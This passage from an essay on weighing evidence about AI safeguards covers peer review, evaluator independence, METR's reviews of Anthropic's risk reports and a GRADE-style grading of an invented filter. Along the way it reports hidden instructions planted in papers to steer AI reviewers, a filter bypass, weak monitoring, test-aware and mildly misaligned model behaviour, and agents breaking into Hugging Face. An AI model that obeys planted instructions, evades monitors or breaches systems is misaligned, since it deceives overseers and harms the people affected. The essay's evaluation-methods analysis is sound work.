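The table describes common practice, from which individual journals, companies and institutes depart in both directions.

| Source | Who looks at it before it appears | What usually escapes them |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | An editor and two or three specialists, often over several rounds | Raw data and code, and whether the result still holds a year later |
| Machine-learning conference paper | Three or more reviewers in a single round, to whom the authors can reply | Whether the code reproduces the figures, and details in long appendices |
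| Workshop paper | A few reviewers, who often look for promising ideas | Most of the experimental detail |
| Preprint | Moderators, who check that it is on topic and looks like research | The argument and the data |
| Company system card | The developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers | Which tests and results the company left out |
| Vendor white paper | The vendor's engineers and marketing staff | Anything that a buyer does not ask about |
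| Government institute report | The institute's staff, and often the developer, who can correct facts | Whatever the developer did not share |
| Forum post | Usually nobody | Everything, until readers comment |

A source's prestige is a poor guide to how closely anyone has examined a safeguard. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, publishes on its own website, but it has had far more access to an AI company than any conference reviewer gets. In 2026 its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

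Forum posts can be worth reading too. In *nostalgebraist's shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist worked through a 120-page system card from Anthropic and still found its conclusions hard to defend from its contents. The writer's remaining trust came partly from using the released model and partly from the company's references to evidence it had gathered but mostly not published. A good journal reviewer would have asked for that evidence, but system cards have no reviewer who can insist on it.

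### "It was peer reviewed, so it can be relied on"

This argument needs at least five premises:

1. The reviewers examined the parts of the study that matter for the decision.
2. They would have noticed a serious error there.
3. Other reviewers would have reached the same verdict.
4. The reviewers read the paper themselves.
5. The paper, if sound, supports the claim that somebody now bases on it.

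Peer reviewers read the manuscript but seldom rerun the experiments, and the test that matters for a safeguard may be an attack that the researchers never tried. A reviewer can point out the gap, but someone has to build the attack to learn whether the safeguard would survive it, which can take weeks. Some of the twelve defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had already passed peer review.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the last, and training made little difference. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of spotting a given error (2.6 out of 9), and three reviewers work independently, all three will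 miss it 36% of the time. The papers described medical trials, so the figure may not apply to machine learning, but there is no obvious reason to expect machine-learning reviewers, who work to tight deadlines, to do much better.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice tested whether different reviewers would reach the same verdict on a paper. In 2014 its programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, sent about a tenth of the submissions to two committees that worked separately. Of the 166 papers that stayed in the experiment, both committees accepted 22, both rejected 101, and they disagreed on 43. Each committee therefore rejected roughly half of the papers that the other accepted. Had they accepted the same number of papers at random, they would have disagreed on about 64, so the reviewing was better than chance, but not by a wide margin.

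The conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, after submissions had grown more than fivefold. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers, and that a rerun would again change about half of the accepted list. Growth had apparently not made the process worse. The analysis also suggests that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, which counts against treating a low acceptance rate as a sign of reliability.

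These experiments measured agreement about which papers to accept. Reviewers reject sound papers for being dull or too similar to earlier work, so two committees could disagree about a paper while both believing its results. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Cortes and Lawrence followed up on the 2014 submissions seven years later. Reviewers' scores had no correlation with later citations among accepted papers, but had some among rejected papers. The two chairs concluded that the process had identified poor papers well but was poor at picking out the good ones. A policymaker can take acceptance as a sign that a paper is probably not terrible.

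It used to be safe to assume that reviewers read the paper themselves. In November 2025 Pangram Labs, which sells a detector of AI-written text, classified 21% of about 75,800 reviews for ICLR, another leading conference, as entirely AI-written. The company benefits from finding AI text, and its detector makes mistakes. But even if it wrongly flagged 5% of human reviews, the true share would still be at least about 17%. ICML, a third large conference, depended less on a detector and hid instructions in papers that would make a chatbot include particular phrases in its review. In March 2026 it rejected 497 papers written or co-written by reviewers who had agreed not to use AI and were caught this way. The method catches only reviewers who give a chatbot the whole file, so it shows only the minimum number who used one.

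AI assistance does not always make a review worse. In a randomised trial at ICLR in 2025, about 27% of the reviewers who received automated comments on their drafts revised those drafts. The danger is that reviewers who paste a paper into the same chatbot will all submit the same opinion. Authors can also try to manipulate the chatbot. In July 2025 the Japanese newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints with hidden instructions for AI reviewers, such as to give only positive comments.

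Fabricated citations are another way to check how closely reviewers read. GPTZero, which also sells detection tools, searched the 4,841 NeurIPS 2025 papers it had collected and in January 2026 reported at least 100 invented references across about 50 papers. Each paper had passed several reviewers. The conference replied that a false reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's findings, which is true, and only about 1% of the papers were affected. But looking up a reference is among the easiest checks a reviewer can make, so a process that misses invented ones gives little assurance that it would catch harder problems, such as a flawed scoring program.

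Even a sound, carefully reviewed paper may not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose reviewers approve a paper that correctly reports that a filter blocks 99% of a fixed list of harmful requests. If a ministry then cites the paper as proof that the filter will stop terrorists, it is making a claim the reviewers never saw.

Acceptance by a reputable venue is therefore evidence, and its strength depends on how much more often the venue accepts sound papers than unsound ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a conference accepts 40% of the sound papers it receives and 15% of the unsound ones. Acceptance then multiplies the odds that a paper is sound by about 2.7 (the likelihood ratio). This would raise a reader's estimate that the paper is sound from 50% to 73%, while rejection would lower it to 41%. An unreviewed preprint gives less reason for doubt than a rejected paper, since most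 papers start out as preprints or something like them. A reader who spends an hour on the methods section will often learn more about a paper than they could from its venue.

### Who paid, who chose the tests and who could withhold results

A study may be rigorous even though the vendor paid for it, and an unpaid outsider may do sloppy work. Independence therefore needs its own questions, and money is only the most familiar of them. (In medicine, the grading system GRADE treats industry funding mainly as a reason to suspect that unfavourable results went unpublished.)

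Whoever chooses the tests can mislead without printing a false number. Suppose a vendor updates a filter in a way that doesn't affect its performance, then runs the old and new versions on twenty benchmarks. The new version will score higher on about ten of them by luck. If the vendor's brochure lists only those ten, it will give the false impression that the update improved the filter, even though every figure is correct.

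Limited access restricts what even a careful outsider can conclude. In June 2026, before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) evaluated it through an API, the interface that lets other programs send requests to a model. METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Its opinion that Mythos 5 continued the existing trend rested partly on "a small amount of additional evidence" that Anthropic itself supplied.

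Control over publication comes in degrees. A veto lets a company suppress a review, and outsiders may never learn that it existed. A right to redact lets the company cut passages, which does less damage if the evaluator can say that cuts were made. Anthropic had a right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

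That reason is plausible, but it still leaves readers in a bad position. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR itself said readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the cuts made the work harder to check.

Results also lose detail before they reach the public. Most, but not all, of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The team added that it would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) carried a summary line saying the company was developing its systems "twice as quickly as last year". That line left out the range, the restriction to well-specified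 tasks and the disagreement within the team.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

The effect of access and withheld evidence is easiest to see in a review that METR published two weeks earlier, on 20 October 2026. METR reviewed Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which assessed the dangers of the company's own models. Misalignment is the tendency of a model to act on aims that its developers did not intend, and the report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from it as "low". The previous rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the 186-page document.

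Anthropic supported the rating with eight claims. One was that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. Several concerned the models' aims, for example that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely to have gone undiscovered. Others were that if a model misbehaved, safeguards such as monitoring its work and restricting its computing environment would probably prevent a catastrophe. The remaining claims covered deliberate tampering and whether the company had considered the right threats. The rating could therefore be correct because the models were too weak to cause a catastrophe, because they had no inclination to, or because the safeguards would stop them.

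Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They call their review "relatively lightweight". They checked Anthropic's reasoning and the evidence it had chosen to write down, but ran no new tests of the models or the monitoring. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it. It made no cuts, and METR says the company's feedback led to minor changes but did not alter any conclusion.

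METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. Its main reason was that the models' capabilities were limited. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, the part of a model's training meant to give it acceptable aims and behaviour. A government that quoted METR as having confirmed that Anthropic's safeguards work would therefore badly misread the review. A stronger model could also remove METR's main reason within months, and the argument that the risk is low would then have to rest on the evidence about safeguards.

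Measuring capability is difficult. In June, METR could not find the limits of Mythos 5 with its tasks, and Mythos 5 was one of the main models that the August report covered. Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. METR had other grounds for its opinion, such as the trend across earlier models, but it agreed mostly because of its view of the models' capabilities, which nobody could measure with much precision.

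METR was harsh about the quality of the evidence. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The second criticism is more damaging. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the methods produce a rating of "low" in 95% of cases where the risk is low and in 80% of cases where it is higher. A rating of "low" would then reduce the odds of a higher risk by only about 16%, so it would be very weak evidence. METR could reject the report's argument and still agree with its conclusion because it had its own reasons for believing it.

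The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such material, since an account of what a monitor misses could help people evade it. But here the omissions made the monitoring look better than it did to people who had read the internal version, and readers of the public version had no way to correct for that.

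### What the company knows and what outsiders notice

Evidence from companies is valuable because outsiders cannot see much of what matters. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its classifiers had had a gap for eleven months, which led the company to revise its earlier rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. An outside tester with ordinary access would have struggled to establish how long the gap had existed. Companies also know about models they never release. According to Brinsa, one of the most useful facts METR obtained for its November assessment was the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees.

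Expertise supports the same conclusion. The people who built a safeguard know which component is fragile, and they can run a million trials on it overnight. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), a White House official makes a version of this argument, saying that the companies have the most expertise in AI and understand what the government's voluntary framework requires.

But the classifier gap also counts against relying on the company alone, since its experts had overlooked it for most of a year. Insiders may also simplify what they know when they publish it. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the real figure could plausibly exceed two. METR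 calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was defensible, but it conveyed more certainty than Anthropic had.

Outsiders have found other kinds of problems. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage its users or its developer, and noted some minor misaligned behaviour that the company's alignment assessment had missed. It considered several of the supporting claims weak without further experiments, and worried that the model's awareness of being tested had distorted the results. METR says it saw an unredacted report, including five passages missing from the public version. It still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because the public had used the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence is useful, but it comes too late to inform a decision about release.

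In November METR reached a similarly mixed verdict on the August report's section about the risks of AI that automates AI research. METR agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

METR agreed with the overall rating in each of these reviews, and also in its first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), for which it received both redacted and unredacted drafts. METR would agree every time if the risk really was low each time, but also if it were unwilling to contradict a company on the main point. As with Kaur's calculation for red teams, the value of a reviewer's approval depends on how often the same reviewer would approve a dangerous system.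 METR's criticisms make it unlikely that it approves whatever it receives, but no public case shows what it would do with a report whose conclusion was false. A company could test this by giving reviewers a risk report with planted errors, much as the *BMJ* did with its papers.

### The dispute over evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every leading AI company give outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared the arrangement to regulators placing supervisors inside banks. Anthropic announced the details on 15 October. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that six METR staff received company hardware, desks and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic kept no veto over their published risk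 analyses. It did keep a right to redact, which it used in November.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts people from the laboratories. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR refuses cash from the laboratories but accepts free use of their models, which is the main thing they sell. Its recent funding includes ten million dollars from a programme at the research organisation RAND. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to end up at METR, but admits having no proof.

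Gyges also objects that METR is too small and has too little power. METR has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. The November assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks. Unlike a bank, which cannot dismiss its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access at any time.

METR has replied to some of this, saying that it takes no funding from the leading laboratories. Bot Mutiny reports that METR used the free tokens in the November assessment mostly to analyse data. Curi describes a second dispute, over METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. One of the lead investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. A METR spokesperson said that he joined after the investigation ended. Critics also point to evaluators'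 links with effective altruism, a movement that has long funded and staffed work on AI risk. Companies and safety officials respond that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at a laboratory are well placed to test its models.

The objection about powers is the hardest to answer because it holds no matter how honest METR's staff are. An evaluator that depends on an invitation has a reason to avoid losing it, and the public cannot tell which questions it decided not to press. Henry Papadatos, director of SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' voluntary measures are good but depend only on the companies' goodwill. A law requiring companies to admit evaluators would remove that dependence.

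The evidence of bias from personal ties is weaker. METR published that Anthropic's report was far from adequate and that most of the key evidence was missing, which would be unlikely if friendships had softened its conclusions. Still, nobody knows what a less friendly reviewer would have added. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public, which would let outsiders examine the matter.

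The alternatives also have problems. Curi mentions contractors such as Booz Allen, which test AI systems for paying clients, and Elon Musk's suggestion that American and Chinese laboratories review one another's models. Competitors have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but few companies would let a rival examine an unreleased model. Government institutes do not depend on the companies for money, but they need the companies' permission to examine models where the law gives them no right of access.

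Even a fully independent evaluator would have to work with an immature science. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports doubts about both the science and the field's independence. Eric Syphard, Booz Allen's head of AI, told Curi that many evaluations leave out how often models create software vulnerabilities and how much their answers to a prompt vary. Some evaluation methods grew out of efforts to advertise what new models could do. Removing every conflict of interest would not have narrowed the range of results in METR's November assessment, where alternative ways of analysing one benchmark index put the acceleration at 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate. METR said that most of these analyses fitted the data about equally well.

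### Questions for a reader who is not a specialist

A reader can ask the following questions about any study of a safeguard, wherever it appeared. Answering them requires no mathematics, and the answers are usually in the methods section, the limitations section or the notes on funding. If the answers aren't there, the reader can ask the researchers.

- What result would have counted as failure, and did the researchers decide this before they ran the test? If nothing could have counted against the safeguard, the success means little.
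- Who chose the tests, and how many did they run in all? A report of five good results is much stronger if there were only five tests.
- What did the evaluators ask for and not receive? An evaluator who lists the refusals gives readers a way to judge how much the conclusion depends on trust.
- Who could have stopped or altered the publication, and did they? "The company could redact and did not" is a different answer from "the company could redact and we may not say more".
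- Could a stranger repeat the work? That takes the prompts, the scoring rule, the version of the model and preferably the raw answers. If the researchers withhold these for safety reasons, it helps if an outsider has seen them.
- Has anybody with a reason to find fault tried to do so? Rivals, critics and people who enjoy breaking things all qualify.
- Which sentence in the conclusion goes furthest beyond the test? It is often the one that ends up in a press release or a minister's speech.
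- Does an outside reviewer agree with the conclusion, with the argument for it, or with both? METR's October review agreed only with the conclusion.

Two hypothetical reports test the same filter. One is a conference paper by the vendor's employees, who tested the filter on 50,000 ordinary messages and published the messages, the scoring rule and both error rates. The other is a blog post by two students who got the filter to pass instructions for making a nerve agent. The students gave their exact method to the vendor and a government laboratory, and both reproduced the attack. The vendor's paper is better evidence for a company that wants to know how many innocent messages the filter will block, despite the conflict of interest. The blog post is enough to show an official that a determined person can get past the filter.

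## How medicine grades evidence

Those questions apply to one study at a time, but most decisions rest on several studies of different kinds, some of which disagree. Medicine has the most developed procedure for judging such studies together, called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). *Assessing causality in epidemiology* describes it as the most widely adopted method of its kind. AI policy still has no established way to certify that evidence is credible, and GRADE is an example of what one could look like.

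### From ranking studies to rating evidence

In 1979 a Canadian task force on routine health checks ranked evidence by study design, with randomised trials at the top and expert opinion at the bottom. Many medical bodies later adopted similar hierarchies. Preferring randomised trials makes sense because chance decides who gets the treatment, so the groups should differ only in the treatment and by luck. In an observational study, patients and doctors decide, so the patients who get a treatment may have been healthier to begin with.

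But ranking studies by design puts a trial that lost half of its patients above a careful observational study. It also gives each study a single rank, even though a study can be reliable about one outcome and unreliable about another. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that knowing which patients got the drug may bias doctors' judgement of how well the patients feel, but can hardly affect the count of who died.

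The GRADE Working Group, which formed in 2000, changed what reviewers rate to the whole body of evidence for each outcome. They rate how certain that evidence makes them that the true effect lies in the range that matters. Over 20 years, the guidance grew to fill many papers, some now out of date. In *Why Core GRADE is needed* (2025), Guyatt, a methodologist at McMaster University in Canada, introduces Core GRADE, a shorter version that the *BMJ* published in seven further articles.

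### Framing the question

Reviewers begin by stating the population, intervention, comparison and outcome (Guyatt, Agoritsas and colleagues, 2025, *Core GRADE 1*), all of which are missing from the question "Does the filter work?"

Reviewers also have to choose whether to rate their certainty that the treatment has any effect or that its effect is at least as large as the smallest difference patients would consider important. Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *Core GRADE 2* how this choice can change the rating. In trials of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the drugs led to 29 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from 6 to 52 fewer. If the smallest important difference is 5 fewer deaths, the whole interval exceeds it and reviewers leave the rating unchanged. If it is 10, part of the interval falls below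 it and they lower the rating by one level.

### The starting level and the reasons to change it

Evidence from randomised trials starts at high certainty, and evidence from other studies of treatments starts at low. The exception is evidence about harms that almost never happen without the treatment. One study followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and found 1.64 cases of bleeding and 0.85 perforations per 1,000 within 30 days. It gives high certainty despite having no control group, because hardly anybody's bowel perforates in a given month without a colonoscopy. Counting a filter's wrongful blocks doesn't require a control group either, because they cannot happen without the filter.

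Reviewers then consider five reasons to lower the rating. The most familiar is risk of bias, the chance that a study's design or conduct pushed its result away from the truth. Reviewers classify each study as low or high risk and check whether the two groups' results agree. In another review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, treatment appeared to shorten hospital stays by 4.4 days in the trials at high risk of bias, but by only 1.0 day in those at low risk. The reviewers used only the low-risk trials and did not lower the rating. If the results had agreed, they would have kept all the trials, because a flawed design doesn't always produce a wrong result. Reviewers lower the rating when high-risk studies dominate, which Guyatt, Wang and colleagues define as carrying more than roughly 55% to 65% of the statistical weight.

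Inconsistency means studies disagree and nobody can explain why. If there is a convincing explanation, such as a difference in dose, reviewers report separate results instead.

Indirectness is the gap between what researchers tested and what the decision concerns. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended them. Laboratory tests later showed that the antibodies poorly neutralised the omicron variant, which had a changed spike protein. No trial had tested the drugs against omicron, but the WHO's panel judged the earlier trials to be very indirect evidence and issued strong recommendations against the drugs (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, *Core GRADE 5*, 2025).

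A study can also be direct evidence for one decision and indirect evidence for another. A trial in Norway, Poland and Sweden assigned more than 84,000 people to be invited to colonoscopy screening or not. Invitations cut bowel cancer by 18%, although many of those invited never came. That result is direct evidence for a government planning to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a patient who wants to know how much attending would help. Using the Norwegian data, the researchers estimated a 45% reduction for people who attend. AI buyers face the same problem if a vendor tests a filter that is always on but customers can switch it off.

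Reviewers judge imprecision by the confidence interval. A review of lower corticosteroid doses for vasculitis, an inflammation of the blood vessels, found 21 fewer deaths per 1,000, but the interval ran from 60 fewer to 36 more. When an interval includes both an important benefit and an important harm, reviewers should lower the rating by two levels. They are also wary of very large benefits in small samples, even when the interval looks acceptable, because later trials often fail to reproduce them.

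The last of the five is publication bias. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judged 38 of 74 registered antidepressant trials positive and 36 negative or questionable. Of the 38 positive trials, 37 were published. Of the other 36, 22 were never published and 11 were published as positive. A doctor who read every published trial would therefore have seen 48 of 51 (94%) presented as positive, although the FDA judged only 51% of all the trials positive. Reviewers can seldom see the unpublished trials, so they look for warning signs, above all a set of small studies that are nearly all funded by industry.

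Reviewers can also raise the rating of observational studies. They may add one level if a treatment at least doubles or halves a risk, and two for a fivefold change, because an unnoticed difference between the groups is unlikely to explain such a large effect. The odds of sudden infant death were 4.5 times as high among babies who slept on their fronts, which is enough to add one level. Reviewers may also raise the rating if the effect grows with the dose, but this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but the real cause was smoking, since heavy smokers also drank more coffee. *Guidance to best tools and practices for systematic reviews* lists a third reason to raise the rating, which Core GRADE drops. It applies when any remaining differences between the groups would have hidden the effect rather than produced it.

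### Four levels, and then a recommendation

The result is one of four levels, each with its own wording:

| Certainty | How reviewers word an important benefit |
|---|---|
| High | The treatment has an important benefit |
| Moderate | It likely has an important benefit |
| Low | It may have an important benefit |
| Very low | It is very uncertain whether it has one |

A claim that a safeguard "may" work would thus have a fixed meaning, which it lacks in a sales brochure.

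*Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025) describes how a panel moves from a certainty rating to a recommendation. The panel weighs benefits, harms and burdens, the certainty of the evidence and what patients value. For decisions about whole populations, it also considers cost, feasibility, acceptability and equity. It makes a strong recommendation if the good consequences clearly outweigh the bad, and a conditional one otherwise. Strong recommendations normally need high or moderate certainty.

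Panels sometimes make strong recommendations on low-certainty evidence. A panel on cow's milk allergy strongly recommended against a preliminary skin test in settings where doctors require a supervised feeding test for the diagnosis anyway, because even an accurate skin test would add nothing there. Conversely, a panel can be highly certain that a treatment helps and still advise against it because the benefit is too small to be worth the trouble.

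### Grading a test

Detectors resemble diagnostic tests more than drugs, and GRADE has a version for tests. Studies of a test's accuracy can start at high certainty without randomisation, because researchers only have to compare each person's test result with their actual condition. To learn whether a drug works, they have to estimate what would have happened without it.

The comparison has to be a fair one. Schünemann and colleagues list the main conditions, most of which translate directly to AI:

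- The study enrols people whose diagnosis is really in doubt, either at random or one after another as they arrive.
- Everybody gets both the new test and the reference standard, which is the best accepted way of establishing the truth.
- Whoever interprets one result does not know the other.
- The researchers fix the threshold for a positive result in advance.

Studies that compare severely ill patients with healthy volunteers break the first condition and make a test look better than it is. A vendor makes the same mistake if it tests a text detector only on raw chatbot essays and prize-winning student essays, leaving out essays that a student wrote and a chatbot polished. Reviewers of the tuberculosis blood tests found 67 studies, most of which had not recruited patients at random or consecutively. They lowered their certainty for that reason and because blinding was missing.

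The reference standard is harder to establish for AI. A laboratory can confirm tuberculosis by growing the bacteria from a sample, but whether a request is harmful is partly a matter of opinion. For example, one set of supposedly harmful prompts included requests for dating advice.

Mustafa, El Mikati and colleagues (2024) advise panels in *GRADE guidance 37* to decide, before rating the evidence, how accurate a test needs to be. Panels do this by considering what happens to people after each kind of result. They then set the boundaries between very accurate, accurate, inaccurate and very inaccurate, and judge imprecision by counting people in a cohort, not by percentages alone. The same detector may therefore count as accurate if a flag only prompts a phone call, but as very inaccurate if it leads to an accusation of cheating.

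### Why accuracy is not yet benefit

Even when we know with high certainty how accurate a test is, we usually have low certainty that using it helps anyone. CT scans miss fewer kidney stones than the older X-ray method, but the extra stones they find are smaller and more likely to pass without treatment. Nobody has run trials of treating those stones, so the benefit of finding them is unknown. Similarly, a new version of a filter may catch more messages than the old one without preventing more harm, if the extra messages are harmless boasting.

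The best evidence on a medical test comes from trials that randomise people to different testing strategies and track their outcomes. Two such trials assigned breathless emergency patients to care with or without a blood test for heart failure. Patients who had the test left hospital sooner, cost less to treat, and died no more often than the others. For most tests no such trial exists, so panels have to link separate evidence on how accurate the test is, what doctors do with the result, and how well the treatment works.

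A World Health Organization panel on cervical screening compared a test for the human papillomavirus with inspection using acetic acid. The test found 95% of precancerous lesions and inspection found 69%, and certainty about these figures was high. But finding a lesion prevents cancer only if the treatment works, and the evidence on freezing the lesions came from observational studies with a high risk of bias. The panel rated the overall certainty as very low because Schünemann and colleagues advise that the rating should be based on the least certain link that is critical to the decision. It still made a conditional recommendation to use the virus test where resources permit.

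Panels can skip the chain if a new test is at least as accurate as an existing one, picks out the same kind of patients and is cheaper or safer. A government replacing one filter with another might sometimes meet those conditions, but a government introducing its first filter cannot, because it has no existing filter to compare it with.

### When a good surrogate result misleads

A surrogate endpoint is a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about, usually because it is quicker to obtain. Doctors in the 1980s knew that patients with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppressed the extra beats, so many doctors prescribed them, believing the drugs saved lives.

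The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, whose main results were published in 1991, tested this. It randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed, so the surrogate result was good in all of them. Of the 755 patients who took one of the drugs, 63 died (8.3%), against 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%). Extra beats predicted death, but suppressing them with these drugs did not prevent it, and the drugs harmed the heart in ways that counting extra beats could not detect.

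Reviewers lower the rating by one or two levels when a study measures a surrogate instead of the real outcome, depending on how likely the outcome is to follow the surrogate. In patients with kidney failure, blood levels of calcium and phosphate are a very indirect guide to broken bones, so reviewers lower the rating by two levels. Bone density is a more direct guide, so they may lower it by one.

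The share of harmful requests that a filter blocks is a surrogate for harm prevented, and it could mislead for similar reasons. The blocking rate could stay high even if blocked users moved to a freely downloadable model that refuses nothing, or if a company trusted its filter enough to cut the staff who used to catch fraud.

### Grading an invented filter

Suppose a consumer protection agency is considering whether every public chatbot should run a filter against requests for help with writing scam messages. The population is everyone who uses such chatbots, including fraudsters who will know about the filter. The intervention is the filter's current version, and the comparison is a chatbot that has only its own trained refusals. The outcomes are scam requests blocked, legitimate requests blocked and money lost to fraud. Having considered what each error costs, the agency wants the filter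 to block at least 80% of scam requests and at most 1% of legitimate ones. It finds four studies, all of them invented:

| Study | Scam requests | Blocked | Legitimate requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor study | 2,000, written by the vendor's staff | 97% | 20,000 | 0.4% |
| Preprint A | 400, from a public list | 91% | none | |
| Preprint B | 300, reworded by students trying to evade the filter | 62% | none | |
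| Government test | 200, sampled from a chatbot's real traffic | 84% | 5,000 | 0.6% |

All four compare the filter's verdicts with labels that people gave to the requests, so the evidence on accuracy starts at high.

The agency next considers risk of bias. The vendor's staff wrote blatant requests and chose the filter's threshold after seeing the results. Preprint A used a list that the vendor may have used to train the filter. The other two studies have no serious flaws. A standard analysis that allows for real differences between studies would give each of the four about a quarter of the weight, so the two sound studies would supply about half. Their results are also well below those of the flawed studies. As in the review of hospital stays, the agency sets the flawed studies aside for this outcome and does not lower the rating. For legitimate requests, the vendor's figure is close to the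 government's, so the agency keeps both.

The two remaining results for scam requests, 62% and 84%, are inconsistent because only the students were trying to evade the filter. The agency therefore rates two separate claims, one about people who don't try to evade the filter and one about people who do.

The agency lowers each of the three accuracy ratings by one level for indirectness. The government tested version 3 of the filter, but the vendor now sells version 5. The students were not professional fraudsters. The legitimate requests came from general users, but the rule would also cover chatbots at banks and charities that write warnings about scams, and a filter could easily mistake those warnings for scams.

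The filter blocked 168 of the government's 200 scam requests, which gives a confidence interval from 78% to 88%. Because this includes values below the required 80%, that rating drops by another level for imprecision. The other two ratings don't drop for imprecision, because the interval for the students' requests, 56% to 67%, is entirely below 80%, and the government's interval for legitimate requests, 0.4% to 0.9%, is entirely below 1%.

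The agency asks the vendor for a list of every test the vendor has run, but gets no reply. That is a reason to suspect publication bias, but the remaining results do not depend on the vendor, so the agency makes no further change.

No study measured money lost to fraud. The agency would have to assume that a blocked fraudster gives up instead of writing the message unaided or trying another chatbot, and that the chatbot would not have refused the request anyway. It has no evidence for either assumption.

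| Claim | Lowered for | Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks at least 80% of scam requests from people who make no effort to evade it | Indirectness, imprecision | Low |
| Blocks less than 80% of scam requests from people who try to evade it | Indirectness | Moderate |
| Blocks at most 1% of legitimate requests | Indirectness | Moderate |
| Reduces money lost to fraud | No direct evidence, untested assumptions | Very low |

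The rule is meant to reduce fraud, so the final rating for the decision is very low. The vendor's 97% figure does not affect this rating. The agency is more certain that the filter is inadequate against people who try to evade it than that it is adequate against people who don't.

The exercise also shows the easiest way to learn more. If the government repeated its test with version 5 and 1,000 scam requests, and the filter again blocked 84%, the interval would run from about 82% to 86%. That would remove both reasons for lowering the first rating, but testing more requests would not improve the last rating.

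### What critics object to

Raters disagree about the same evidence, but less so when they use GRADE. In a 2013 study by Reem Mustafa, Nancy Santesso and colleagues, 25 people rated the evidence for 16 outcomes. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, two raters reached about 0.3 when they gave a general impression and about 0.7 when they used GRADE. All the raters had practised first and more than half belonged to the GRADE Working Group, so ordinary users probably agree less.

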